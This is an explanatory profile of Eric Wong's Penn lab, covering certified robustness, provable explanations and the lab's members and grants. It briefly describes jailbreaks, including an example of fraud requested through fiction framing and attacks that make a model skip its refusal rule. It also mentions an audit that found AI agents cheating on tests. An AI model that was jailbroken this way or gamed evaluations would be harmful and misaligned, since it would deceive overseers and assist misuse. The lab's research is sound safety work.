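# Eric Wong's research group at Penn and the spread of its methods

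## Who has worked with Eric Wong at Penn

Eric Wong is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, where he has led a machine learning group called Brachio Lab since 2022. The group works on proving that models are robust, explaining their predictions and testing the safeguards of language models. Other researchers have adopted several of the resulting tools, but it is often misleading to call them the lab's own. Wong wrote the convex_adversarial code, which proves image classifiers robust, as a doctoral student elsewhere. PAIR and JailbreakBench, two tools for testing language models, have first authors advised by other professors. To assign credit, we first need to know who belonged to the group and who worked alongside it.

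Wong spent nine years at Carnegie Mellon University, first as an undergraduate in computer science, then as a doctoral student in machine learning under Zico Kolter. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists his 2020 thesis as *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks to adversarial examples*. From 2020 to 2022 he was a postdoctoral researcher with Aleksander Mądry at MIT, where his research expanded from proofs to include making neural networks easier to debug. He joined Penn as an assistant professor in autumn 2022.

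Eric Wong describes his lab's work as debugging machine learning and "making systems actually do what we want them to do". In the opening slides of his first course at Penn, *Debugging Data & Models* (2022), he divides the field into failure modes, such as bias or data that drift away from what the model saw in training; debugging tools, such as explanation and verification; and repair, which includes retraining a model to be robust. On its blog, the lab still describes its work in much the same way, as studying how and why machine learning fails and developing ways to fix it.

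Wong's thesis dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly changed on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. For example, if someone puts a few stickers on a stop sign, a self-driving car might misclassify it as a speed limit sign, even though human drivers can still tell it's a stop sign.

One response is to collect such tricks and train the model to resist them, but the next trick may still work. Another is to look for a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about a model's output that holds for every input in a stated set, or with a stated probability. Similarly, engineers can calculate that a lift will hold any group of passengers up to its weight limit without testing every group. A certificate doesn't cover inputs outside its set, just as the calculation doesn't cover loads above the limit. Wong worked on an early industrial case at the Bosch Center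 for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and 2020, where he built a neural network to stand in for a physical sensor in the fuel injection of truck engines, then verified its worst-case error under conservative assumptions about sensor noise.

A feature attribution explains which parts of an input a prediction depended on. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the attribution might highlight the applicant's income and years in their current job. The applicant would want to know that these factors actually decided the outcome, but an attribution doesn't automatically guarantee this.

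A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a fraudulent email from a bank, but write it when the user asks for it as part of a scene in a novel about a con artist. Wong sees jailbreaks as a new form of an older problem, the adversarial example, and he titled a 2023 keynote "Adversarial Prompting: Return of the Adversarial Example".

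A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare a new one against, much as a drug company tests a new painkiller against aspirin. A researcher who runs PAIR as a baseline has used it, but perhaps only to show that another method works better.

### The doctoral students

Wong's CV, last updated in May 2025, names nine doctoral students, seven master's students and five undergraduates, and no postdocs. These are the doctoral students, with the CV's expected thesis dates where no later news exists:

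| Student | Co-adviser | Main subject | Thesis and later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton Xue | Rajeev Alur | Specifying, verifying and explaining models | Finished 2025; postdoc at UT Austin in January 2026 |
| Weiqiu You | None | Explanations built from groups of features; medical AI | Expected spring 2026 |
| Helen Jin | None | Evaluating explanations | Expected summer 2026 |
| Chaehyeon Kim | None | Explanations that experts can interpret | Expected spring 2028 |
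| Shreya Havaldar | Lyle Ungar | Cultural bias in language models | Expected spring 2026; still a student in March 2026 |
| Adam Stein | Mayur Naik | Combining language models with programs; auditing AI agents | Expected spring 2026; still a student in July 2026 |
| Davis Brown | Hamed Hassani | Automatic evaluation of language models | Expected spring 2029 |
| Cassandra Goldberg | None | Trustworthy and responsible AI | Expected spring 2029 |
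| Vitoria Guardieiro | Rajeev Alur and Lyle Ungar | No joint paper with Wong by May 2025 | Expected spring 2029 |

Wong's CV lists no co-adviser for Guardieiro, but the department's directory at Penn names Alur and Ungar, and Penn's entry for Alur also lists Guardieiro among his students. The arrangement may be newer than the CV.

Several early members were at Penn before Wong. Jin (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2024) and You (2024) both say they began their doctorates in 2020. Jin spent three years in Dan Roth's group, working on how computers understand language, before joining Brachio Lab in September 2023. Xue had also been at Penn for years when Wong became a co-adviser that summer. Goldberg, by contrast, joined the lab as a first-year student after a degree at Bowdoin College. The group therefore included people who had trained elsewhere in the university, and some of that training shows in what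 they wrote.

Xue's first adviser, Alur, works in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. He is the founding director of the ASSET Center, Penn's centre for safe, explainable and trustworthy AI, to which Wong also belongs. Xue's dissertation, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), applies formal logic to language models. It starts from a set of facts and a set of rules of the form "if A, then B". A model that reasons properly should keep every fact it has, apply every rule whose condition is met and conclude nothing else. A jailbreak is then an attempt to make the model violate one of these requirements, for instance by getting it to overlook the rule requiring it to refuse.

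The experiments partly support the theory. In one, a language model had to say what it could make from some materials. Near-gibberish at the end of the prompt made it skip the rule that wool gives string, so its answer left out both string and the fishing rod that needs string. Xue and colleagues also derived attacks from the theory alone and tried them on small trained models. The attacks that erase a fact or suppress a rule succeeded, but the one that should have forced an arbitrary conclusion failed. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave the suppressed rule less attention (the weight a model places on each earlier piece of text) in several layers, as the theory predicts. Xue says that further experiments must confirm that those layers matter.

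Wong and Alur were co-authors of that work. The next part of the dissertation makes one family of verification methods faster, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. Wong was not a co-author of the papers behind it, which Xue lists with Alur, Lars Lindemann and, on one of them, Robey, Hassani and George Pappas. A good deal of the dissertation was therefore done outside Wong's lab, though the last part, on guarantees for feature attributions, is joint work with him. Xue has since moved to the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning at UT Austin, and Xue's interests now also include theorem proving and code generation.

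Stein's research also spans machine learning and programming. According to Stein's page at the University of Pennsylvania, the aim is to work out which parts of a task to leave to a language model and which to give to a program that a computer can execute exactly. In one project, the system writes and checks a new program for each problem. A more recent project looks for safety violations across many traces, the step-by-step records of AI agents using tools, and it found widespread cheating on popular tests of agents. As with the sticker on a stop sign, the worry is that the output looks right but the system did not do what it was supposed to.

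Brown works on finding such gaps without waiting for an expert to notice them. Fixed tests often miss important failures, and then someone has to read through a model's answers and write a new test by hand. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) automates that step by building new evaluations for a given model. The method found hundreds of revealing tasks, about ten times as many as earlier work. Brown's coauthors include two of Wong's other doctoral students (Jin and Havaldar), a master's student, Prithvi Balehannina, and both of Brown's advisers.

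Havaldar's subject is the furthest from proofs, as no certificate exists for qualities such as politeness in Japanese. MIT's 2025 Rising Stars profile, *Shreya Havaldar*, describes work on measuring and reducing cultural bias in language models. The Computational Social Listening Lab's page, also titled *Shreya Havaldar*, adds an interest in how models handle context-dependent language across cultures. Her work shares a broader aim with Wong's other work, which is to check a model against what people want from it.

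### Chao and Robey

Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey have often written with Wong, but neither was his student. Chao names Edgar Dobriban as his adviser and Wong and Hassani as collaborators. In December 2025 he was in the final year of a doctorate in statistics. Robey received his doctorate in electrical and systems engineering in August 2024, advised by Hassani and Pappas. He then became a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon with Zico Kolter, Wong's former adviser, and consulted for the AI security company Gray Swan. He held both posts from September 2024 to May 2026, according to his CV.

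The press has sometimes gotten this wrong. In December 2023, WIRED credited a method to "a research group led by Eric Wong", in a passage that Robey reproduces among the coverage of his jailbreaking work. The mistake is understandable, because Wong's name comes last on the papers for both PAIR and JailbreakBench, and in machine learning the last place usually goes to a senior author. But Dobriban, Hassani and Pappas are also authors of both papers, and they were the ones advising Chao and Robey.

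These collaborators brought expertise from their own fields. Dobriban's page, *Edgar Dobriban*, lists him as a professor of statistics at Wharton, Penn's business school, with a second appointment in computer science and interests ranging from uncertainty quantification to AI safety. Working in the same area, Chao and colleagues showed that the ordinary average remains optimal for data that have shifted since they were collected, provided the shift is bounded in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into another. The usual advice for such data is to use a more robust measure, such as the median. Wong had used the same distance in 2019 to define a new kind of adversarial example, so he and Chao shared a mathematical tool before either turned to chatbots.

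Robey's background is closer to engineering. He draws on statistics, optimisation and control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine such as a robot within safe limits. His advisers, Pappas and Hassani, have since made AI safety an explicit aim of their work through the ASSET Center's *Robust Machine Learning* project, which applies lessons from adversarial machine learning to problems such as hallucination and existential risk. Wong's formal link to this side of Penn is Brown, whom he advises with Hassani. Wong also organises a weekly seminar for researchers in formal methods and machine learning, which about 18 people attend.

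### The grants

Two grants from 2025 give the best idea of where Wong wants to take his research. The US National Science Foundation awarded him $675,000 over five years, under its CAREER programme for younger faculty, for "Certified Explanations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". The project combines two of the ideas above, certificates and feature attributions. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, is paying $450,000 over two years for "Towards Robust Generative AI with Adaptive Risk Evaluations", through its AI2050 fellowships. Its profile of him, *Eric Wong*, lists him as a 2024 fellow and focuses on misuse, including generative AI that helps people extort or harass others or that reveals personal data. Amazon had already awarded $70,000 and computing time in 2024 for research on the adversarial manipulation of prompts.

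Wong receives larger sums through team grants. He is a co-investigator on five, worth $19.45 million in total, though only part of that can have reached his lab. The largest, $6.85 million from the federal health research agency ARPA-H, is for explainable AI that helps doctors choose treatments. Alur is on three of the five grants, Naik on two and Hassani on one, and all three also share students with Wong.

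In *Eric Wong*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, Wong asks what safety research can achieve at all against a highly capable AI adversary. He argues that a lasting safety mechanism must be designed for a system that may be more capable than its overseers, and must not depend on that system having flaws to exploit. Much of the work on jailbreaks does not meet this standard, since it finds flaws in current models. Certificates come closer because they hold against any attacker who stays within the stated set, however clever, but a clever attacker has good reason to go outside it.

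## The convex_adversarial code and certified robustness

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter wrote the convex_adversarial code at Carnegie Mellon in 2017 and 2018, about four years before Wong started his group at Penn. The code trains image classifiers and proves, for individual images, that no small change will make the classifier mislabel them. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) notes that before the review period for one recent conference had ended, attackers had already broken many of the defences submitted to it. Wong and Kolter wanted a guarantee that would hold even against an attacker who knows everything about the model.

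### How the method works

The method starts from the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. Each pixel may change by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With ε = 0.1, an attacker can alter every pixel of a handwritten digit at once, but each by no more than a tenth of the range. A sticker on a stop sign falls outside this set because it changes a few pixels by much more.

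A classifier passes an image's pixels through layers of neurons to compute one score per class, then picks the class with the highest score. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called the ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. Certifying an image means showing that the true class keeps the highest score under every allowed change. This is hard because each ReLU has two cases, so the number of combinations can double with every neuron, and a network can have thousands of neurons.

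Wong and Kolter first compute a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on each neuron's input, over all allowed changes. If both are positive, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs 0. Neurons where ℓ is negative and u is positive are harder to handle, so for these they use a convex relaxation, which replaces a hard set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it. They replace the bent line of the ReLU with the triangle between that line and a straight line joining its two ends. The output can then be anything that is at least 0, at least the input, and at most u(input − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

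Suppose ℓ = −1 and u = 1. The upper edge of the triangle is then (input + 1)/2. When the input is 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.5.

With every ReLU relaxed, finding the worst case becomes a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear limits. Here that sum is the margin, the true class's score minus another class's score. If the minimum margin is positive against every other class, the image has a certificate. The proof also holds for the real network because the relaxed set includes everything the real network can do.

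A safe image can still fail to get a certificate. Take a toy network with two pixels, each of which may change by up to 0.5. Neuron A receives the sum of the two changes, and neuron B receives the change in pixel 1 minus the change in pixel 2. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, as in the example above. Let the margin be 1.2 minus the sum of the two neurons' outputs. If both pixels rise by 0.5, A's input is 1 and B's is 0. The true outputs are also 1 and 0, so the margin is 0.2. No allowed change gives a smaller margin, so the image is safe. But the relaxation allows B to output 0.5 at input 0, which lowers the margin to −0.3, and the proof fails.

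Solving a full linear program for every image and every class would take far too long, so Wong and Kolter compute a bound on the answer instead. Every linear program that seeks a minimum has a partner problem, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a number that the minimum can't fall below. A reasonably good solution is therefore enough for a proof, and they compute one in a single pass backwards through the network. This pass uses the network's weights in reverse, much as ordinary training does to work out how each weight contributed to an error. At each neuron it multiplies by 0 if the neuron is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − ℓ) if it could be either.

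In the toy network that last factor is 0.5. Both neurons reduce the margin, so each passes back −0.5. These values add up to −1 for pixel 1 and cancel for pixel 2, so an attacker who changes pixel 1 can reduce the margin by 0.5. The method subtracts another 0.5 per neuron for the slack in the relaxation. This gives 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.3, the same result as the full linear program.

The bounds ℓ and u come from the same calculation, which treats each neuron's input in turn as if it were the network's final output. This step takes the most computation because it needs a separate pass for every pixel and for every neuron that could be either on or off.

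For an ordinary network, the resulting bounds are nearly useless. At ε = 0.1, they certified none of the test images for Wong and Kolter's standard classifier of handwritten digits, though a strong attack fooled it on only 82% of them. Wong and Kolter therefore train the network on the bound itself. Training normally lowers a loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are, and their version computes this loss from the worst-case margins. The network then learns weights that make it both accurate and easy to certify. The code's README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes this as a drop-in replacement for the usual loss function.

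### The results and the scaling paper

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter reached a robust error of 5.8% at ε = 0.1. The robust error is the share of test images without a certificate, so no attack within the limit could cause more errors than that. The only other guarantee of this kind, from work published at about the same time, was 35%. Wong and Kolter's method raised the ordinary error from 1.1% to 1.8%. Training took five hours and required between a hundred and a thousand times the usual computation. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, the ordinary error rose from 9.4% to 21.7%.

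*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which Wong and Kolter wrote with Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, reduced the computation the method required. In the original method, computation could grow with the square of the number of neurons. The new version sends a fixed number of random vectors through the network and estimates the necessary sums from the median of the results, so computation grows only in proportion to the network's size. Ten random vectors were enough for the small MNIST network, and each pass through the training images took less than a minute on one graphics card. An estimated bound doesn't prove that a network is robust, but computing the exact bound is feasible once training is over.

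The team also derived the dual separately for each type of layer, so the code can assemble the backward pass for many network designs, including residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

Their other change was to use a cascade, a sequence of classifiers in which each one handles only the images that the earlier ones couldn't certify. The best cascade cut the robust error on MNIST to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it cut the robust error at ε = 2/255 to 36.4%, against a previous best of 80% from another team. Most of that gain came from better single networks, since the best one reached 46.1% without a cascade. The cascade also misclassified more unaltered photographs than that network did, 35.9% against 31.7%. In a footnote, the team acknowledge the irony that their paper is about scaling but goes no further than CIFAR-10.

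### Who used it, and how

Some researchers used the code to train their own networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) trained MNIST networks with it at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and recorded the exact version of the code. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) also trained networks with it to study how good relaxations can get.

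Tjeng and colleagues also downloaded trained networks from the repository to test their verifier, MIPVerify. MIPVerify considers both cases of each undecided ReLU, so with enough time it gives an exact answer. For the network with the 5.8% bound, the true figure was 4.38%, so about 144 of the 10,000 test images were safe but had no certificate. The gap was much wider at ε = 0.4, where the bound was 62.5% and the true figure was 49.0%.

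Exact verifiers ran quickly on these networks. MIPVerify took 3.5 seconds per image on the downloaded network and almost 40 times as long on a network of the same design trained on adversarial attacks. The downloaded network had about 121 undecided neurons per image, compared with 546 for the other, so the verifier had far fewer cases to check.

Similar networks became standard test cases for verifiers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) uses a dataset called OVAL, built around three CIFAR-10 networks that its creators trained with Wong and Kolter's algorithm. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses the same three networks, called base, wide and deep. Networks with these names also appeared in the OVAL21 benchmark at VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers, according to the reports on *The Second International Verification of Neural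 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). The benchmark's organisers chose a separate ε for each image so that every problem would be hard. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still uses OVAL21. This is reuse of the method, though the people who trained the networks may not have run the original code.

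A third group used Wong's work mainly as a baseline. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained some networks with Wong's method, but their main comparison is with his published results. They report cutting the robust error from 3.67% to 2.23% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and from 78.2% to 68.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The 3.67% and 78.2% figures match those for Wong and colleagues' single networks.

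That comparison is a little unfair to Wong on MNIST, because Gowal and colleagues checked their own networks with an exact solver, while Wong's figures came from the looser relaxation. When Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on Wong's large MNIST network, its measured robust error fell to 2.74%, so more than half of the apparent gain may be due to better checking. On CIFAR-10, the same verifier lowered the figure for Wong's network only to 77.6%, so most of the improvement there was real.

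### Loose bounds and later methods

The obvious objection to Wong and Kolter's method is that its bounds are loose and still take a lot of computation. Salman and colleagues tried to tighten them by solving the linear program exactly instead of taking the shortcut through the dual. This took more than 22 years of processor time, and the bounds barely improved. The smallest successful attacks they found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest input changes that the relaxation could prove harmless. They concluded that any method that relaxes the network layer by layer in this way has the same limitation.

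The shortcut adds some slack of its own because it effectively gives the lower edge of the relaxation the same slope as the upper edge. With ℓ = −1 and u = 1, this allows an output of −0.5 at input −1, although a ReLU's output is never negative. A later verifier, CROWN, lets the two slopes differ, and Salman and colleagues say it outperforms verifiers that keep them equal. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation of single neurons that beats the best possible result under Salman's barrier.

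Branch and bound is another way past the barrier. It splits an undecided neuron into its two cases and bounds each one separately. Splitting both neurons in the toy network gives four cases. In each, the outputs add up to at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the image is certified. But the number of cases can double with each neuron split, so good verifiers relax most neurons and split only where necessary.

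For training, however, the field moved towards even looser bounds. Interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues used, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron and ignores how neurons depend on each other. In the toy network, it would let both outputs reach 1 at the same time, giving a margin of −0.8. But it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, and Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained this way adapt until the bounds become tight. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the success of loose relaxations to their smoothness, which makes training easier. Tighter relaxations are still better for checking a finished network.

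De Palma's own method trains a network on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds and makes it imitate a teacher network trained only on attacks. The teacher illustrates why certificates need special training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it withstood a strong set of attacks on 73% of test images, but a verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried.

The student does much better. These are its error rates on CIFAR-10 beside those from 2018:

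| Classifier | Robust error, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary error | Robust error, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, best single network | 46.1% | 31.7% | 78.2% | 71.3% |
| Wong and colleagues, best cascade | 36.4% | 35.9% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| De Palma, student network | 35.6% | 18.4% | 65.0% | 44.8% |

At the smaller ε, the robust error has hardly changed since the 2018 cascade, even though De Palma used branch and bound to check the student. Ordinary error has improved much more, falling by almost half. That matters in practice because few people would accept a classifier that gets a third of unaltered photographs wrong in return for a guarantee about the rest.

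Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, are also cautious about recent progress. Most papers report a single trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, which can make whichever method the authors tuned best look better than it is. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method across the whole range of trade-offs, they found smaller advances than earlier work had suggested, especially at larger ε.

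They cite Wong and Kolter for the idea of training on a guaranteed bound, but the methods they compare compute that bound from intervals. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bounds are central to all recent state-of-the-art certified training. De Palma computes them with auto_LiRPA rather than convex_adversarial. The convex_adversarial repository had 381 stars and 83 forks (copies made by other programmers) in December 2024, but it was last updated in February 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms. Researchers now mostly cite the work or test verifiers on networks trained with its algorithm, and seldom seem to run the code.

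## Explanations with guarantees

The certificates in Wong's early work cover a classifier's answer but not the reasons for it. His doctoral students at Penn tried to extend the same kind of proof to explanations. Wong calls this "explaining models with provable certificates", and his NSF grant now funds it.

Anton Xue made the first attempt in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023), which gives the example of a goldfish photograph. SHAP, a popular attribution method, selects the quarter of the picture that matters most to a classifier, and the classifier still labels the picture "goldfish" when shown only that quarter. But revealing one more small square of the same photograph changes the label to "axolotl", which makes the explanation hard to trust.

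An explanation is stable if the prediction made from its selected features stays the same whichever other features one reveals. The pictures in these experiments are divided into 64 squares. With 16 selected, there are 2^48 (about 280 trillion) possible combinations of the others, far too many to check. Xue and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, that the prediction stays the same if one reveals any set of up to r more squares, where r is called the radius.

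### Smoothing by dropping features

They get this guarantee by smoothing, which means running a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combining the answers. Other researchers, including Kolter, had already used smoothing to certify classifiers, and the jailbreak defence SmoothLLM later applied it to prompts. The usual version for images adds random noise to the pixels. Xue and colleagues instead multiply each square by 1 or 0, keeping it with probability λ and blanking it otherwise, because added noise could leak information from squares that the explanation had left out.

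The smoothed classifier's confidence in a class is its average confidence over all these copies. Suppose someone reveals one more square. It survives the random dropping in only a fraction λ of the copies, and the other copies don't change at all. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, so it can change by at most 1 in any copy, and the average can change by at most λ. Revealing r squares can therefore change it by at most rλ. In the worst case, the top class loses that much and the runner-up gains that much, so the gap between them shrinks by 2rλ. The prediction is safe until the gap closes, which gives:

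radius = gap / (2λ)

Suppose the smoothed classifier is given only the explanation, and its confidence in the top class is 0.6 higher than in the next. With λ = 1/8, the radius is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, so adding one or two squares cannot change the answer, but adding three might. With λ = 1/4 the radius falls to 1.2, and with λ = 1/2 it falls to 0.6, which is too small to guarantee the answer when even one square is added.

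If the computer decided independently whether to keep each square, an exact average would require 2^64 copies. But the proof only requires that each square be kept with probability λ, so the decisions can depend on each other. Xue and colleagues link them so that only 64 patterns can occur, then run the classifier on all 64. This makes the average exact and the guarantee certain.

A small λ has a drawback: the classifier receives very little of the image. At λ = 1/8, a copy of a 16-square explanation contains two squares on average. Xue and colleagues retrained their models on partly blank images to prepare them for this, but accuracy still fell as λ fell, especially for ResNet50, an older type of image classifier. They argue that newer transformer-based models handle this well, and they describe the overall loss of accuracy as small. In a paper two years later, Xue, Wong and other co-authors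 called the trade-offs severe.

The guarantees are also modest. The gap can't exceed 1, so at λ = 1/8 the radius is at most 4 of the 64 squares. Even with a gap of 1, proving full stability this way would require a λ of about 1/48, which leaves roughly one square of a whole picture visible at a time. The smoothed models seem to be much more stable than this method can prove. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, the models often withstood changes to as much as half of the image. They wrote that stability need not depend on smoothing, but they knew of no other workable approach.

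### Estimating stability by sampling

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, the group (Jin, Xue et al., 2025) measures how often adding features to an explanation changes the prediction, rather than whether any addition can. The original definition, which they call hard stability, treats an explanation that fails for one addition in a million the same as one that fails for almost all of them. Their alternative, soft stability, uses the stability rate, which is the probability that the prediction stays the same after revealing a random set of up to r extra features.

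They estimate this rate much as a pollster estimates support for a candidate. They draw N random sets of extra features, run the classifier on each and count how often the prediction survives. For the estimate to be within ε of the true rate, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both 0.1, this is 2.996/0.02, or 150 samples after rounding up. If the prediction stays the same in 141 of them, the estimate is 94%, and one can be at least 90% confident that the true rate is between 84% and 100%. A picture with more squares needs no more samples, just as a poll of a larger population needs no more respondents. The method works on any classifier without altering it, whereas the 2023 guarantee applies only to the smoothed version.

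The drawback is that the guarantee no longer covers the worst case. If 6% of additions change the prediction, someone who wants to discredit the explanation can search for them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical guarantee may not be enough in some high-stakes settings. They also offer a sampling test for hard stability, which needs just 22 samples at the same settings. But if all 22 pass, this shows only with 90% confidence that at most 10% of additions change the prediction. That is much weaker than the certainty smoothing provides within its small radius.

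Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,000 photographs, each divided into 196 squares, and more than 10,000 tweets. On the photographs, the smoothing guarantees covered at most 2 added squares for λ = 1/4 and 4 for λ = 1/8, while sampling still gave useful figures for much larger additions. Sampling also showed differences between attribution methods that the smoothing guarantees barely showed. On images, SHAP and the similar method LIME gave more stable explanations than gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random choice of squares. The results were less clear for RoBERTa, the language model that read the tweets. The attribution methods looked much alike, and smoothing could compete with sampling for small additions, but only with heavy smoothing (λ = 1/8).

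Mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or more, generally made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues explain this by writing the classifier's output as a sum of contributions from groups of features, where a group counts only if all its members are visible. Random dropping leaves all k features of a group visible with probability λ^k, so smoothing weakens the contributions of large groups most. In their simplified model, if the proven limit on how often additions change the prediction is 20%, smoothing with λ = 0.5 lowers it to 10%.

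### Stable but wrong

A stable explanation can still be bad. One that selects the whole picture is perfectly stable, because no features are left to reveal. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and say a good explanation should also be concise, though their method can't guarantee that. They also want the explanation to be consistent, meaning that the selected features alone lead to the same prediction as the full input.

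An explanation can meet these conditions and have a valid certificate but still omit what the user most needs to know. Suppose a classifier labels an image "goldfish" if it contains either a goldfish or a glass bowl. For a photograph of a fish in a bowl, an explanation that highlights only the fish is concise, consistent and stable. But it doesn't show that the classifier would also label an empty bowl "goldfish."

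The tests also depend on how a model reacts to blank squares, which rarely appear in real photographs. Jin and colleagues list the choice of masking as a limitation. Xue has since written a paper with Wong and Shailesh Sridhar, one of Wong's master's students, on correcting for the bias that missing features cause.

### Groups of features

Weiqiu You instead built the explanation into the model's calculation. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) begins with why scores for single features can misdescribe a model. Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 if a message contains both "bank" and "password", and 0 otherwise. An attribution that scores each word separately and adds up the scores must get something wrong. If each word gets 0.5, the total is right for the pair but wrong by 0.5 for each word on its own. If each gets 0, the single words are right but the pair is wrong by 1. Whatever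 the scores, the errors for the pair and the two single words add up to at least 1. Giving the pair one score of 1 as a group removes the error.

Weiqiu You and colleagues prove a lower limit of this kind for a family of formulas with correlated features, and their calculations show that it grows exponentially with the number of features. They also prove that if a formula is a sum of m products, m groups are enough to describe it without error. The groups have to be the right ones, though, and nobody knows in advance what those are for a real neural network.

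Sum-of-Parts learns which features to group. It trains a component to select up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features. An existing classifier, left unchanged, makes a separate prediction from each group. Another trained component gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final answer is the weighted sum of the predictions. The weights therefore show exactly how much each group counted, but how the classifier turns a group's pixels into a prediction remains as opaque as before.

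Such a system could cheat if the component that picks the groups worked out the answer itself and encoded it in their shapes. To test for this, You and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the shapes alone. It was right 0.10% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 13.40% for groups from one rival method.

On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%, the lowest of any model with this kind of built-in explanation. A model based on SHAP had an error rate of 30.6%. But the original classifier's error rate was only 9.7%, so a user who wants an exact account of the weights has to accept almost three times as many mistakes. The gap was smaller on a reading comprehension test, where Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 36.6% and the original classifier 31.8%.

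You's co-authors include cosmologists, who used the method on a problem of their own. They want to know how much of the universe's energy density is matter (Ω_m) and how unevenly that matter is spread (σ_8). Neither can be measured directly, so researchers simulate universes with known values and train networks to infer the values from maps of matter. You and colleagues looked at which structures their network relied on:

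| Structure | Average weight for Ω_m | Average weight for σ_8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voids (large regions with little matter) | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Clusters (small, dense regions) | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Voids and clusters both mattered more when the network was inferring Ω_m than when it was inferring σ_8. Many voids accounted for a whole prediction on their own, while most clusters contributed only part of one. The importance of voids agrees with earlier research on maps with little noise. The difference between Ω_m and σ_8 is new, but it describes a network trained on simulations, so cosmologists would still have to check whether it applies to the real sky.

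### Features that experts recognise

Voids and clusters are useful in an explanation because cosmologists already think in those terms. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) test in *The FIX Benchmark* whether automatic methods find such features across different fields. They worked with experts to assemble six datasets: maps of matter, signals from supernovae and similar objects, polite and rude messages in four languages, emotional Reddit comments, chest X-rays, and images from gallbladder surgery.

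For the surgical images, surgeons had outlined structures such as the liver and gallbladder. The benchmark compares each proposed group of pixels with the outline it fits best, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. If a gallbladder covers 100 pixels, and a group includes 80 of them plus 20 others, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. Each pixel then gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if none do, and the final score is the average over all pixels. Where no outlines exist, the experts supplied a formula instead. For the maps of matter, the formula gives higher scores to groups that are purely void or purely cluster.

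Existing methods did poorly. On the surgical images, Segment Anything, a large model built to outline objects, scored 0.36. Treating the entire image as one group scored 0.46, the best result. Under the benchmark's formula, that score is the share of the image that the largest outlined structure fills, so a method can get the top score here without finding anything. On the maps of matter, random groups scored 0.551 and the best method 0.559. Jin and colleagues conclude that the field needs better methods, but these results suggest that the scoring could also be improved. Another weakness is that the X-ray outlines come from a model rather than from radiologists.

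The group has since applied the idea of expert features to text-based explanations in *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025). Its co-authors include specialists in surgery, critical care and heart medicine.

### Checking a chain of reasoning

Language models often produce their own explanations as step-by-step reasoning. Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024) studied such reasoning in *Logicbreaks*, using a logical model of how instructions are overridden that later became part of Xue's dissertation. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, You, Xue and colleagues (2025) return to certificates and ask whether each step follows from what came before.

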